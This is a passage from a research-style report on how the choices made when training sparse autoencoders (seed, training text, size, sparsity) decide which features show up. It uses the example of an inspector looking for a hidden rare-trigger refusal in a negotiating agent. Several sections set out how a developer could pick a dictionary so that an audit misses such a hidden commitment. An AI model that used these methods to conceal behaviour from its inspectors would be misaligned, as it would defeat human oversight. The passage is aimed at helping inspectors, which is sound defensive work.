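Stable and unstable features also have different labels. A typical unstable feature responds to the letters "Tor" at the start of a word, while a typical stable one responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among features with reasonably accurate labels, the word "substring" appears in the labels of 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 correctly guessed from the label alone whether a feature was stable in 88 of 100 cases.

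### The subspace that unstable features share

The directions of unstable features follow a pattern, so these features are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues took all the unstable directions from one run and computed the few axes that best summarise them. The same axes summarised the unstable directions from other runs almost as well. The unstable directions therefore occupy the same region of activation space in each run, but the particular directions listed as features differ between runs.

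A synthetic test shows how this can happen. Gerasimov and colleagues generated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. Dictionaries trained from different seeds recovered the eighty almost every time. They also recovered the plane, but the twenty features in it had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. With so many directions crowded into two dimensions, many different sets of entries can approximate the same data, much as p and q could replace a and c in the earlier example.

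A commitment's direction could therefore be missing from the list of features and still lie in the region that every run recovers. An inspector who already knew the direction could look for it there, but the region alone would be little help in finding an unknown direction, because it is large and its dimensions are unlabeled. Gerasimov and colleagues put the region's effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors really uses, at 59% to 65% of the activation's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500. The study also did not show that every unstable feature in a real network arises this way, as its discussion of limitations acknowledges.

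### Why important features might be safe

If the features that recur across seeds account for most of the activation, changing the seed looks like a poor way to hide anything important. A commitment that turns acceptance into refusal has to change the activation enough to affect later layers, and features that change the activation a lot tend to recur.

This argument can still hold when the commitment rarely takes effect. Lim and colleagues tested how well a feature's properties in one run predict whether other runs will have it. They scored each property by the chance that it ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The frequency with which a feature is active scored only 0.61, compared with 0.80 for the damage to the reconstruction when the feature is removed and 0.78 for the feature's average strength. They measured the damage and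 the strength only on tokens where the feature is active, so rarity does not lower either measurement. A commitment that seldom takes effect but is strong when it does would look like a feature that recurs.

Evidence also suggests that recurrence reflects something the network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. A feature found in nearly every run is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the dictionary's training.

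On this view, a chooser who tries different seeds will mostly swap one set of word-fragment features for another, while the feature behind the refusal keeps reappearing. This is persuasive for behaviour common in the training text. A seller's habit of haggling over price, for example, would affect so many tokens that a dictionary would almost certainly include a feature for it. But even a stable feature may be missing from one run in twenty, so a chooser who can train many dictionaries in private may still find one that lacks it.

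### A commitment with a rare trigger

The tenth-round refusal is a harder case. The average unstable feature is active on 0.18% of tokens, or 1,800 per million. If the refusal comes up at one token in 100,000, as in the earlier arithmetic, it is active on only 10 per million, which makes it 180 times rarer.

Song and colleagues have the closest evidence on features this rare. They paired features across TopK dictionaries trained with different seeds on Pythia-160M, and grouped the pairs by how often the features were active.

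| Active tokens per million | Features | Mean cosine between partners |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

A refusal that comes up on 10 tokens per million belongs in the second row. The mean there is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.7, but the standard deviation is 0.295, so many features have close partners and many others have poor ones. If the refusal came up only once per million tokens, it would belong in the first row, where the mean is below the threshold. Rarer features are therefore less likely to recur, but frequency alone doesn't determine whether they do, which fits the weak score that Lim and colleagues found for frequency.

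Lim and colleagues' more encouraging result about strong features does not extend to the refusal. They left out every feature that was active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens (about 76 times per million), because its statistics would be unreliable. This cutoff would have excluded a feature for the refusal.

These figures also leave out features that no dictionary has learned. Song and colleagues built synthetic data with 800 true features in ten equal groups, ranging from common to rare, and trained dictionaries with only 80 entries. The number of entries a group received grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4, so a group ten times rarer than another got about 25 times fewer entries. In a larger simulation, the rarest features could be learned inconsistently or not at all. If no run learns a commitment, it has no reappearance rate, and the chooser would not need to look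 for a favourable seed. An inspector who repeated the training with other seeds would see a harmless-looking dictionary each time and might be reassured by the agreement.

The masking experiment also can't rule out that a single unstable feature is decisive. About 1,600 features in the GPT-2 dictionary were unstable, and if one of them controlled the refusal, removing it would hardly change the average loss. The experiment showed only that random groups of unstable features matter little on ordinary text. The labels are no safer a guide, because a trigger may be an odd string of characters, and its feature would then resemble the word-fragment features that recur least.

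No published study seems to have measured how often a feature that is both rare and decisive reappears across seeds. Song and colleagues list "less frequent yet potentially critical features" as a problem for future research. Measuring this would require a network with a known commitment, dictionaries from many seeds, and enough triggered examples to recognise the relevant feature in each dictionary.

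### Importance, direction and effect

It is also unclear whether features recur because they matter to the network's behaviour. If that were the reason, dictionaries trained only to preserve behaviour should be especially stable. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained such dictionaries on GPT-2 by dropping the reconstruction error from the loss and penalising any change in the network's predictions when the dictionary's output replaced the activation. Two of these dictionaries with different seeds learned quite different features. In the same study, ordinary ReLU dictionaries agreed well across seeds, and so did behaviour-trained dictionaries whose loss also required the activations at later layers to match.

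This suggests that much of the agreement between ordinary runs comes from requiring accurate activations, and that many sets of features can produce the same behaviour. The evidence is indirect, because the behaviour-only dictionaries produced quite different activations in the later layers and may not describe the network's own computation. Braun and colleagues define importance by the network's behaviour on its training distribution, so a rare refusal would count for little by their standard too.

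Features that match in direction also don't always match in effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature, separately removed its partner in a dictionary trained with another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the partners, so the matching was better than random pairing. But in one setting, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though both their encoder and decoder cosines exceeded 0.7.

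A feature can therefore count as having reappeared even though removing it has a different effect. Suppose one dictionary has a feature whose removal stops the tenth-round refusal. A second dictionary may have a feature with a similar direction that is active in fewer final rounds or at lower strength, so removing it might leave the refusal in place. Li summed the effects over hundreds of images, so even a matched pair that passes could differ in effect on a single decisive input. Lim and colleagues found that matched features in language models are mostly active on the same tokens, but they note that this doesn't show that the features have the same causal role.

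Even if every seed produced the same entries, the commitment might not have an entry of its own. In the three-direction example, every run that reached the optimum would return dictionary 2. All four of its entries would have a reappearance rate of 1, but their labels would cover only price, deadlines and the final round.

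## A refusal feature that depended on the training text

Changing the training text goes further than changing only the seed, because it changes what the dictionary has a chance to learn. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained two dictionaries on the same chat model, using different text for each, and checked how well each one represented the model's refusal of harmful requests. This refusal is a useful stand-in for a commitment because it is a fixed disposition with a recognisable trigger. But it comes up far more often in ordinary use than a tenth-round refusal would, and nobody was trying to hide it.

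### The refusal direction

The researchers could grade the dictionaries because they knew in advance what to look for. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that one direction controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing this direction from the activations stops a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

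To find the direction, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. At each layer and token position, they subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one, much as an inspector could find c in the three-direction example. Each difference, r, was a candidate direction, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions.

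The name "refusal direction" is slightly misleading. The two sets of instructions differ in whether they are harmful, so r may partly represent harmfulness as well as refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) describes a separate direction for harmfulness, computed at the last token of the instruction itself. Adding either direction made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, but the two had opposite effects on a specially designed task. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the cosine between the two readings is only 0.16, according to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026).

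A commitment might split in the same way into two directions, one for recognising the tenth round and another for refusing. A dictionary could then include the first, which looks innocent, and leave out the second.

### Two dictionaries with similar scores

The 2024 experiment used Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, an Alibaba model with only half a billion parameters. The researchers trained one dictionary on the Pile, a large collection of general text, mostly from the web, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations between people and chatbots. Both were ReLU dictionaries with 32,768 features, read the same middle layer, and were trained on 400 million tokens. The researchers also put the web text into the model's chat format, as if each passage were a user's instruction, so that formatting wouldn't explain any difference between the dictionaries.

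They then tested both dictionaries on both kinds of text.

| Dictionary | Tested on | Average active features | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-trained | Chat text | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% |
| Web-trained | Chat text | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% |
| Web-trained | Web text | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% |
| Chat-trained | Web text | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% |

On chat text, the web-trained dictionary is clearly the worse of the two, because it explains less of the variance even though it uses more features. But an inspector would notice this only by comparing the two dictionaries, since 95.1% of loss recovered does not look alarming by itself. If the chooser reported each dictionary's scores on the kind of text it was trained on, the two would look about equally good.

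### Looking for refusal in each dictionary

The researchers next computed the refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, once from the real activations and once from each dictionary's reconstructions. In the notation used earlier, the reconstructed version is

r̂ = W_dec (z̄_harmful − z̄_harmless)

where z̄ is the average code over one set of instructions. The decoder's offset cancels in the subtraction. So r̂ is a weighted sum of dictionary directions, and each feature's weight is the difference between its average strength on harmful and on harmless instructions. The chat-trained dictionary's r̂ was much closer to the true direction, both in cosine similarity and in squared error.

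They also asked how many features it takes to express refusal. They ranked each dictionary's features by the size of their weights, took the top k, and found the combination of those k directions that came closest to r. It took more than 32 features from the web-trained dictionary to get closer to r than a single feature from the chat-trained one.

The features were also active on different text. In the chat-trained dictionary, the two features with the largest weights were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The third, with a negative weight, was active at the end of harmless requests. In the web-trained dictionary, the top feature was often active at the end of an assistant's answer, and the second was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. An inspector reading descriptions of the web-trained features would have no reason to suspect that they were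 related to refusal.

The web-trained dictionary had one feature that pointed somewhat towards refusal. It was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and the researchers took it to be a general feature for mentions of harm. Removing its direction from the model suppressed refusal less than removing the direction of the best feature from the chat-trained dictionary.

Two further comparisons help show that the text was responsible. A dictionary trained only on users' instructions, about 100 million tokens with no replies, still beat the web-trained one on many of these tests. The researchers also trained dictionaries on the base model, the version of Qwen before any chat training. A base-model dictionary trained on chat text represented the chat model's refusal direction better than a chat-model dictionary trained on the Pile, so for this purpose the text mattered more than the version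 of the network.

### How common a concept must be

The researchers' explanation was that a dictionary with about 32,000 features is too small to include one for something rare. Web text often mentions harm but rarely contains instructions to do harm, so the web-trained dictionary learned the general feature.

Other work from 2024 supports this. Researchers trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, and checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had a feature of their own, using 100 to 200 names in each category. Names that appeared often in the training text nearly always had a feature, and rare ones usually didn't. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every borough of London, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

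They also found a rough rule. A dictionary has an even chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency is slightly below

1 / (number of features that are ever active)

By this rule, a dictionary of 32,768 features would have an even chance of including something that occurs once every 33,000 tokens or slightly less often. A tenth-round refusal, at one token in 100,000, is about three times rarer. The rule was based on the names of things in a much larger model, so for a behaviour it gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

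In the Claude experiment, the dictionaries' training text closely resembled the text Anthropic had used to train the model. A rare concept could therefore be missing from a dictionary because it seldom appeared in the dictionary's training text or because the model had learned it poorly. The Qwen experiment helps separate these explanations because both chat-model dictionaries were built for the same network, which therefore can't account for the difference between them.

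The web-trained dictionary seems to have preserved part of refusal through small contributions from many features, without a single feature for it.

### Leaving the trigger out of the text

If the rule roughly holds, a larger dictionary can make up for a rarer trigger. But if the trigger never appears in the training text, neither a larger dictionary nor retraining on the same text with other seeds will help.

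The machinery company could leave the trigger out of the dictionary's training text in two ways. It could train the dictionary on general web text, which contains very few ten-round negotiations by software agents. Or it could train on its own negotiation records and cut each one off after the ninth round. The second dictionary might fool an inspector more easily, because it would have detailed and accurate features for haggling and would score well on negotiation text.

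Those scores would reveal the gap only if someone computed them on the missing part. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compares dictionaries trained only on an assistant's turns with dictionaries trained on the user's turns as well. At the deepest layer tested, both had an error of 0.088 on the assistant's turns. On the user's turns, the assistant-only dictionary had an error of 0.272 and the other had 0.101. An inspector who saw only the errors on the assistant's turns could not have told the dictionaries apart. The omitted turns made up half of every conversation, whereas a missing tenth round would affect far fewer tokens.

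Listing the documents used would not be enough either, because the chooser can also select among the activations those documents produce. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on the same stream of text but kept only 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations. They selected activations either at random or by favouring those far from the ones already selected. Random selection preserved reconstruction better, while the second method gave better label scores in 79% of matched comparisons. So a chooser could defend an unusual selection rule by pointing to better label scores. This particular rule probably favours rare situations, which would help the inspector, but a chooser doesn't have to use it.

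Training a dictionary on less data can also look harmless. Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations only modestly worse than those trained on 500 million. If refusals occurred at one token in 100,000, the smaller sample would contain about 50 of them and the larger one about 5,000.

An honest developer could produce the same gap without meaning to, and Google DeepMind seems to have come close. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from its interpretability team, explain that the original GemmaScope dictionaries for chat models were trained on general text formatted as user prompts, not on the models' own conversations. The team later decided that this was possibly a poor choice because the dictionaries might have missed features specific to chat. Nobody would call that concealment, but a company with something to hide could follow the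 same recipe and give the same reasons, so an inspector can't infer intent from the gap alone. It would be harder to find an innocent explanation for records that stop after the ninth round.

### Concepts the dictionary never saw

A dictionary can still have features that pick out a situation left out of its training text. *PEAK* (2026), which uses a small dictionary to erase concepts from a generative model, reports a test with the video-game character Mario, who was absent from the dictionary's training prompts. The method compared the features active on Mario prompts with those active on other prompts, and found features specific enough to erase Mario while leaving other objects mostly intact.

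This is evidence against the chooser's plan, but the test depended on knowing to look for Mario. The comparison needs Mario prompts, just as finding the refusal would need examples of tenth rounds. Someone who only read the labels would probably not have learned that the model could draw Mario. A cartoon character also has a lot in common with other characters and objects in the training prompts, while an odd rule about the tenth round might have less in common with the training text.

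*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that features can combine to detect an unseen concept but may cover only part of it, and that training for reconstruction does not guarantee how features behave outside the training text. Even information that is easy to read from the original activations can be hard to recover from the features. On a small set of images, a simple classifier that read the activations scored 0.998 out of 1, while the best combinations of features scored 0.897 and 0.752 for the two types of dictionary. The classifier used more information from labelled examples, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

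### How far the refusal result holds

The Qwen researchers acknowledged that they studied one small model and one type of dictionary, and that they trained only one dictionary on each text. Some of the difference could therefore come from the random seed. Only repeated runs would settle this, but the seed seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as one feature against more than 32, especially since ReLU dictionaries are the type that Paulo and Belrose found to be more stable across seeds.

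Later papers mostly agree that training a dictionary on narrower text gives more specific features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* reports that dictionaries trained on medical text had more specific and more interpretable medical features than the general-purpose GemmaScope dictionaries. It gives the same explanation as the Qwen researchers, that a dictionary has a fixed number of features and broad text forces it to use them on the most common patterns.

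Smith and colleagues found a smaller benefit from training dictionaries on chat text. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, including prompts disguised in ways absent from the detector's training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, was almost perfect. A detector using one dictionary feature could not fit its training examples, and one using about 20 features fitted them but did worse on the new disguises. Further training on chat text improved the dictionaries but closed only about half the gap to the probe. Probes trained on the dictionaries' reconstructions also did worse than probes trained on the real activations, so the dictionaries were apparently discarding relevant information. This fits the warning in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide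 to performance on the tasks people care about.

The right kind of training text helps, but it may not be enough. The harmful-intent task is also much easier than finding an unknown commitment, because the team had thousands of labelled examples of what it was looking for.

### Old features with a new role

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) question whether refusal is simply missing from dictionaries trained on general text. They trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on the base version of Gemma-2-2B, using 2 billion tokens of general text, and applied it to the chat version. They then picked the features whose activity rose most on harmful instructions and measured how closely a weighted sum of them could match the chat model's refusal direction.

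One feature reached a cosine of 0.10 with the refusal direction, eight reached 0.30, and 64 reached 0.51. In a best fit of this kind, the features capture a share of the direction's squared length equal to the square of the cosine, so even 64 features captured only about a quarter of it. Still, when Galichin and colleagues removed the combined direction from the chat model, refusals fell about as much as when they removed the true one. Adding the combined direction to harmless prompts produced refusals only about half the time.

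The same procedure applied to the base model's activations selected mostly different features, with 5 of the 64 in common. Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training changed when existing features are active, which they call feature drift, and did not have to create new features for refusal.

This partly helps an inspector, because a dictionary made before the commitment existed may already contain the directions that carry it. It also fits the Qwen result, where the directions for refusal were available in the base model and chat text seems to have helped the dictionary gather them into one feature instead of many. But a chooser could also exploit drift. If a company supplied a base-model dictionary with labels written from the base model's activity, each label might accurately describe what the feature used to respond to. The dictionary would still reconstruct the chat model's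 activations fairly well, since Galichin and colleagues found a loss of only 7 to 8% in most models. To find a feature's new role, the inspector would have to relabel the dictionary using the current network.

### Adding the suspected situation

If a dictionary misses a situation because its training text rarely contains it, the obvious remedy is to add text about that situation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports preliminary results from trying this for biological weapons. Even the dictionary of 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet had few features on the subject, and the most relevant ones concerned dangerous or illegal items in general. After the team added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mix, new dictionaries had features specific to the topic, such as one for discussions of modifying pathogens.

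The rough frequency rule suggests how much text an inspector would need. A dictionary of 32,768 features trained on 400 million tokens would have an even chance of learning a refusal feature if the refusal came up on about 12,000 of those tokens. At ten such tokens per negotiation, that is about 1,200 negotiations that reach the tenth round, which a language model could write cheaply. The records may not need to include the agent's refusals, because the Qwen dictionary trained on instructions alone also did well, but they would have to bring the network to the point of refusing.

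Smith and colleagues tried something similar, with less encouraging results. They added the prompts from their harmful-intent task to the dictionary's training text, repeating them different numbers of times, and found no significant improvement in detection. The extra prompts may have added little new information, since there were only about 4,000 of them and the dictionary was already training on chat text. Smith and colleagues also used a different test from Anthropic, which had looked for more specific features and found them. They tested whether the features worked as well as a direct probe.

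Either way, someone has to suspect the situation before adding it to the text. An inspector who wrote 1,200 negotiations of nine rounds each would get a dictionary that covers haggling better but would still miss the refusal. Inspectors who choose their own text avoid the chooser's omissions, but they can still leave out the same situation because they did not think of it.

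## Features that disappear when size and sparsity change

Even with the right training text, someone has to decide how many features the dictionary will have and how many may be active at once. Developers usually justify these settings by cost or reconstruction error, but they also affect which features the dictionary contains, and this may not be apparent from the labels.

### A spelling feature that skips "short"

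In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied naming the first letter of a word, a task with known answers. They used Gemma-2-2B and its GemmaScope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations, then looked for the feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's direction.

In one layer 3 dictionary, a feature appeared to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are on S-words with the share of S-words that activate it, was 0.81. But it was not active on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A feature for "short", "SHORT" and other variants was active instead.

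The "short" feature also carried the spelling information. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main feature's cosine. But it was about five times as strong on that word, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Removing it hurt the model's ability to name the letter far more than removing any other feature. When Chanin and colleagues first took the probe's direction out of the feature, removing the rest had no significant effect.

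This is absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate where a more specific feature has taken over its role. An inspector who saw the reasonable labels "starts with S" and "short" would have no reason to suspect that the first feature had exceptions.

### Why the sparsity term rewards absorption

Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the training loss. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for everything else about "short". Both have length one and they are perpendicular. Since "short" always starts with S, f₂ never occurs without f₁. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

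encoder directions: f₁ − δf₂ and f₂

decoder directions: f₁ and f₂ + δf₁

On any other S-word the activation is f₁. The first feature has strength 1, the second has strength 0, and the reconstruction is exact. On "short" the activation is f₁ + f₂. The first feature now has strength 1 − δ and the second has strength 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

This is exact for every δ, so the reconstruction error is the same with or without absorption. The total activity is not. If "short" makes up a share p of the inputs and other S-words a share q, the average activity is

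p(2 − δ) + q

which is lowest at δ = 1, where the general feature is silent on "short".

The proof overstates the saving from absorption because it allows the second decoder direction to be longer than one, whereas many training recipes fix that length at one. With the length fixed, absorption still gives a saving, but only as large as the one in the three-direction example.

Absorption also helps TopK dictionaries, because it frees a place for another active feature. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained one on simulated data. Absorption can occur even when the specific concept doesn't always imply the general one. In a simulation where the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature's strength still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present.

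### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in real dictionaries by counting only clear cases. A word counted only if the probe classified it correctly while all the main features for that letter were inactive. One other feature, pointing at least slightly in the probe's direction, also needed to have by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. It is probably an underestimate, because it misses words where the general feature is only weakened and words where several features share its role.

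By this measure, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. No dictionary's letter features matched the probes. In dictionaries with few active features, the letter features were usually right when active but missed many words. In those with many active features, they missed few words but were often wrong when active. The researchers doubt that any choice of size or sparsity would remove the problem.

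Absorption may be unusually bad for spelling, because thousands of specific words imply each first letter. Few situations would imply a given commitment, so fewer features could absorb it.

### Features that only larger dictionaries have

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time, and measured the reconstruction error. The error fell if the feature supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked, and rose if the smaller dictionary already represented that information. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they classed a feature as new if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, a threshold that predicted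 the effect on the error fairly well.

Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no counterpart in the smallest. Adding such features to the smallest dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest features in the smallest dictionary had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. Dictionaries of the same size matched on 94% of their features, so seed differences would explain little of this gap.

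Someone choosing a dictionary could defend a small one fairly easily. An eightfold increase in size, from 12,288 to 98,304 features, raised loss recovered only from 97.1% to 98.0%.

Larger dictionaries also contain features that combine several concepts, as dictionary 2 did in the three-direction example. In an illustration from Leask and colleagues, a large dictionary has a feature for each of nine colour-shape combinations, such as "blue square", but no feature for "blue" alone.

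To test whether real features are combinations like this, they trained a second dictionary on the decoder directions of the one with 49,152 features. This "meta-dictionary" had 2,304 entries, used about four to rebuild each direction, and explained 55% of the variance. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that was given the labels of a feature's entries picked the feature's own label from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The entries also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

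Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features, though they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

### Too few active features

A chooser can also set a low limit on the number of active features and defend it as easier to read. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested the effect of such a limit on simulated activations built from known concepts. One test used five concepts, with two present on average, and the first tended to occur alongside each of the other four. A dictionary that was allowed two active features on average learned all five concepts. They started another dictionary at the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active features on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and the features for the other four concepts each picked up part of the first.

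In a larger test with 50 concepts, an average of 11 were present at a time, but the dictionary could use only 5. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true concepts under the same limit. An inspector who chose the dictionary with the lower error would therefore have rejected the correct one. Allowing too many active features also caused mixing, but many features stayed correct, while allowing too few affected every feature.

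Nobody knows the right number of active features for a real network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating a rise in the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions as a warning sign, because it rises when features share mixed-in components. In dictionaries of 32,768 features for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this average rose sharply when the number of active features fell below about 200. Dictionaries near that number were also the best at detecting known concepts from a few features. Many published dictionaries use fewer than 100 active features, so someone who chose 50 would be following common practice.

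The measure can stay nearly flat over a wide range, so it is better at ruling out numbers that are clearly too low than at finding the best one. Results at 750 active features also suggest that one setting can be too high for some features and too low for others. If the results on Pythia-70M carry over, fewer features would recur across seeds with 200 active than with a lower setting. Lim and colleagues found that far fewer recurred in that model with 256 active than with 64.

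### What each type of encoder can find

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each type of encoder can isolate only concepts arranged in a certain way. A ReLU feature is active when a weighted sum of the activation's entries passes a threshold, so it is active for every activation on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU, a variant that sets strengths below a learned cutoff to zero, has the same kind of boundary. Suppose a network stored the round number as a distance along one direction, and an agent refused only in round six. A single ReLU feature along that direction could be active from round six onward, but not in round six alone.

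A TopK encoder keeps only the k most active features for each input, so the boundaries depend on angles and are more flexible. But k is the same for every input, whether its concepts take up one dimension or several. Hindupur and colleagues cite refusal as a concept that may need several dimensions, although Arditi and colleagues controlled it with one. In tests on synthetic data and real activations, dictionaries missed concepts that did not fit their encoder's assumptions. A new encoder designed for such concepts found some that the others had missed.

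Smaller design choices matter too. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, analysed dictionaries that have no offset and whose encoder and decoder share directions. In these dictionaries, training pushes features that are active together towards right angles, while an offset or a separate encoder lets them overlap. The absorbing solution in the proof above needs different encoder and decoder directions, so a dictionary with shared directions could not contain it in exactly that form. However, their analysis takes the set of active features as given, so it doesn't settle which concepts get a feature.

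### Evidence that features persist

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary.

A general feature can split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, then return at larger sizes. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature for words starting with "a" activated on 96% of the words starting with "ab" and 88% of those starting with "ap". With 2,048 features, the corresponding feature activated on only 24% and 34%, because separate features for "ab" and "ap" activated instead. In much larger dictionaries, a general "a" feature reappeared. The drop in coverage disappeared when the smaller dictionaries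 could use as many active features as the largest, which suggests that too tight a limit on the number of active features caused most of the splitting.

This is good news for an inspector looking for common concepts. But the theorem behind these predictions guarantees a feature for a concept only if it is frequent enough compared with the combined frequency of all the concepts too rare to fit in the dictionary. A rare commitment would not meet that condition. We also don't yet know whether the results hold for the internal layers of a model that writes text or negotiates.

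### A refusal split among many features

A commitment with a broad trigger could split like the "a" feature. Suppose the machinery agent refuses every offer in twenty situations, such as the final round of a tractor sale or any talk where the buyer mentions a rival. Each situation implies refusal, just as "short" implies S. A dictionary could then have twenty features, each with a label that accurately describes its inputs, such as "final round, tractor sale". Each feature would carry part of the refusal direction, and no active feature would represent refusing in general.

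The rough frequency rule from the Claude experiment gives an idea of when this could happen. If the refusals together occurred at one token in 1,000, each situation would account for about one in 20,000. A dictionary of about 1,000 features would have an even chance of including the general refusal but would be very unlikely to include the separate situations. A dictionary of 32,768 would probably have features for most of the situations, and those could absorb the refusal. The smaller dictionary might well reveal more about this commitment.

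By contrast, someone choosing the dictionary would hide the tenth-round refusal more easily with a small dictionary than by splitting it. The refusal is so rare that a dictionary would need about 100,000 features for a 50% chance of including it, and several times that many to split it by type of machine.

### Asking for a range of settings

An inspector who doesn't know how broad the trigger is therefore needs both small and large dictionaries. The inspector could reasonably request the nine sizes that Peng and colleagues used, each with several limits on active features and all trained on the same text. Four limits per size would make 36 dictionaries, which would take a lot of compute for a large network but make it harder to pass off one convenient setting as the natural choice. The inspector could then use the cosine measure to identify settings with too few active features.

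The inspector could also trace features from small dictionaries into larger ones. If a feature in the small dictionary is active in twenty situations, and the large dictionary has a separate feature for each, those twenty features are worth testing together. The original feature's label might not help, because a labelling model given twenty situations with little in common might label the feature incoherent.

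If the inspector already suspects refusal and knows its direction, comparing that direction with each feature is quicker. But the 0.7 cutoff used to match features would be far too strict, because the "short" feature had a cosine of 0.12 with the spelling direction. The inspector should multiply each cosine by the feature's usual strength when active.

A meta-dictionary might still help when only one large dictionary is available. In the Einstein feature, the entry for words starting with a capital E looks much like an absorbed spelling feature, and a refusal direction shared by twenty features might show up in the same way. Chanin and colleagues also think this approach is promising. But the GPT-2 meta-dictionary left 45% of the variance unexplained, and a small refusal component could easily be in the unexplained part.

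Using dictionaries with a range of sizes and sparsity levels would not fill a gap in the training text, or reliably separate a refusal from a single trigger that always accompanies it. If all the dictionaries used ReLU encoders, they would also share blind spots, so the inspector should ask for more than one type of encoder.

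## A dictionary picked by the party under inspection

The seed, the training text, the size and the sparsity limit all affect which features a dictionary contains, and a developer can defend almost any choice on ordinary grounds. The researchers who measured these effects had no reason to want a particular feature missing, but a developer under inspection may. A bank has a similar conflict of interest when it explains its own decisions.

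*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) discusses a bank whose machine-learning system refuses someone a loan. When the applicant asks why, the bank supplies the explanation, knowing that the applicant may use it to argue that the refusal was discriminatory. Bordt and colleagues call this an adversarial context. The bank would rather give an explanation that nobody can contest, whereas everyone in a cooperative context, such as engineers debugging their own system, wants the most informative one.

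### How a bank can choose its reasons

The explanations come from separate algorithms that run after the decision and work for almost any model. Some score how much each fact about the applicant contributed to the decision. Others produce counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision, such as an income 10,000 euros higher.

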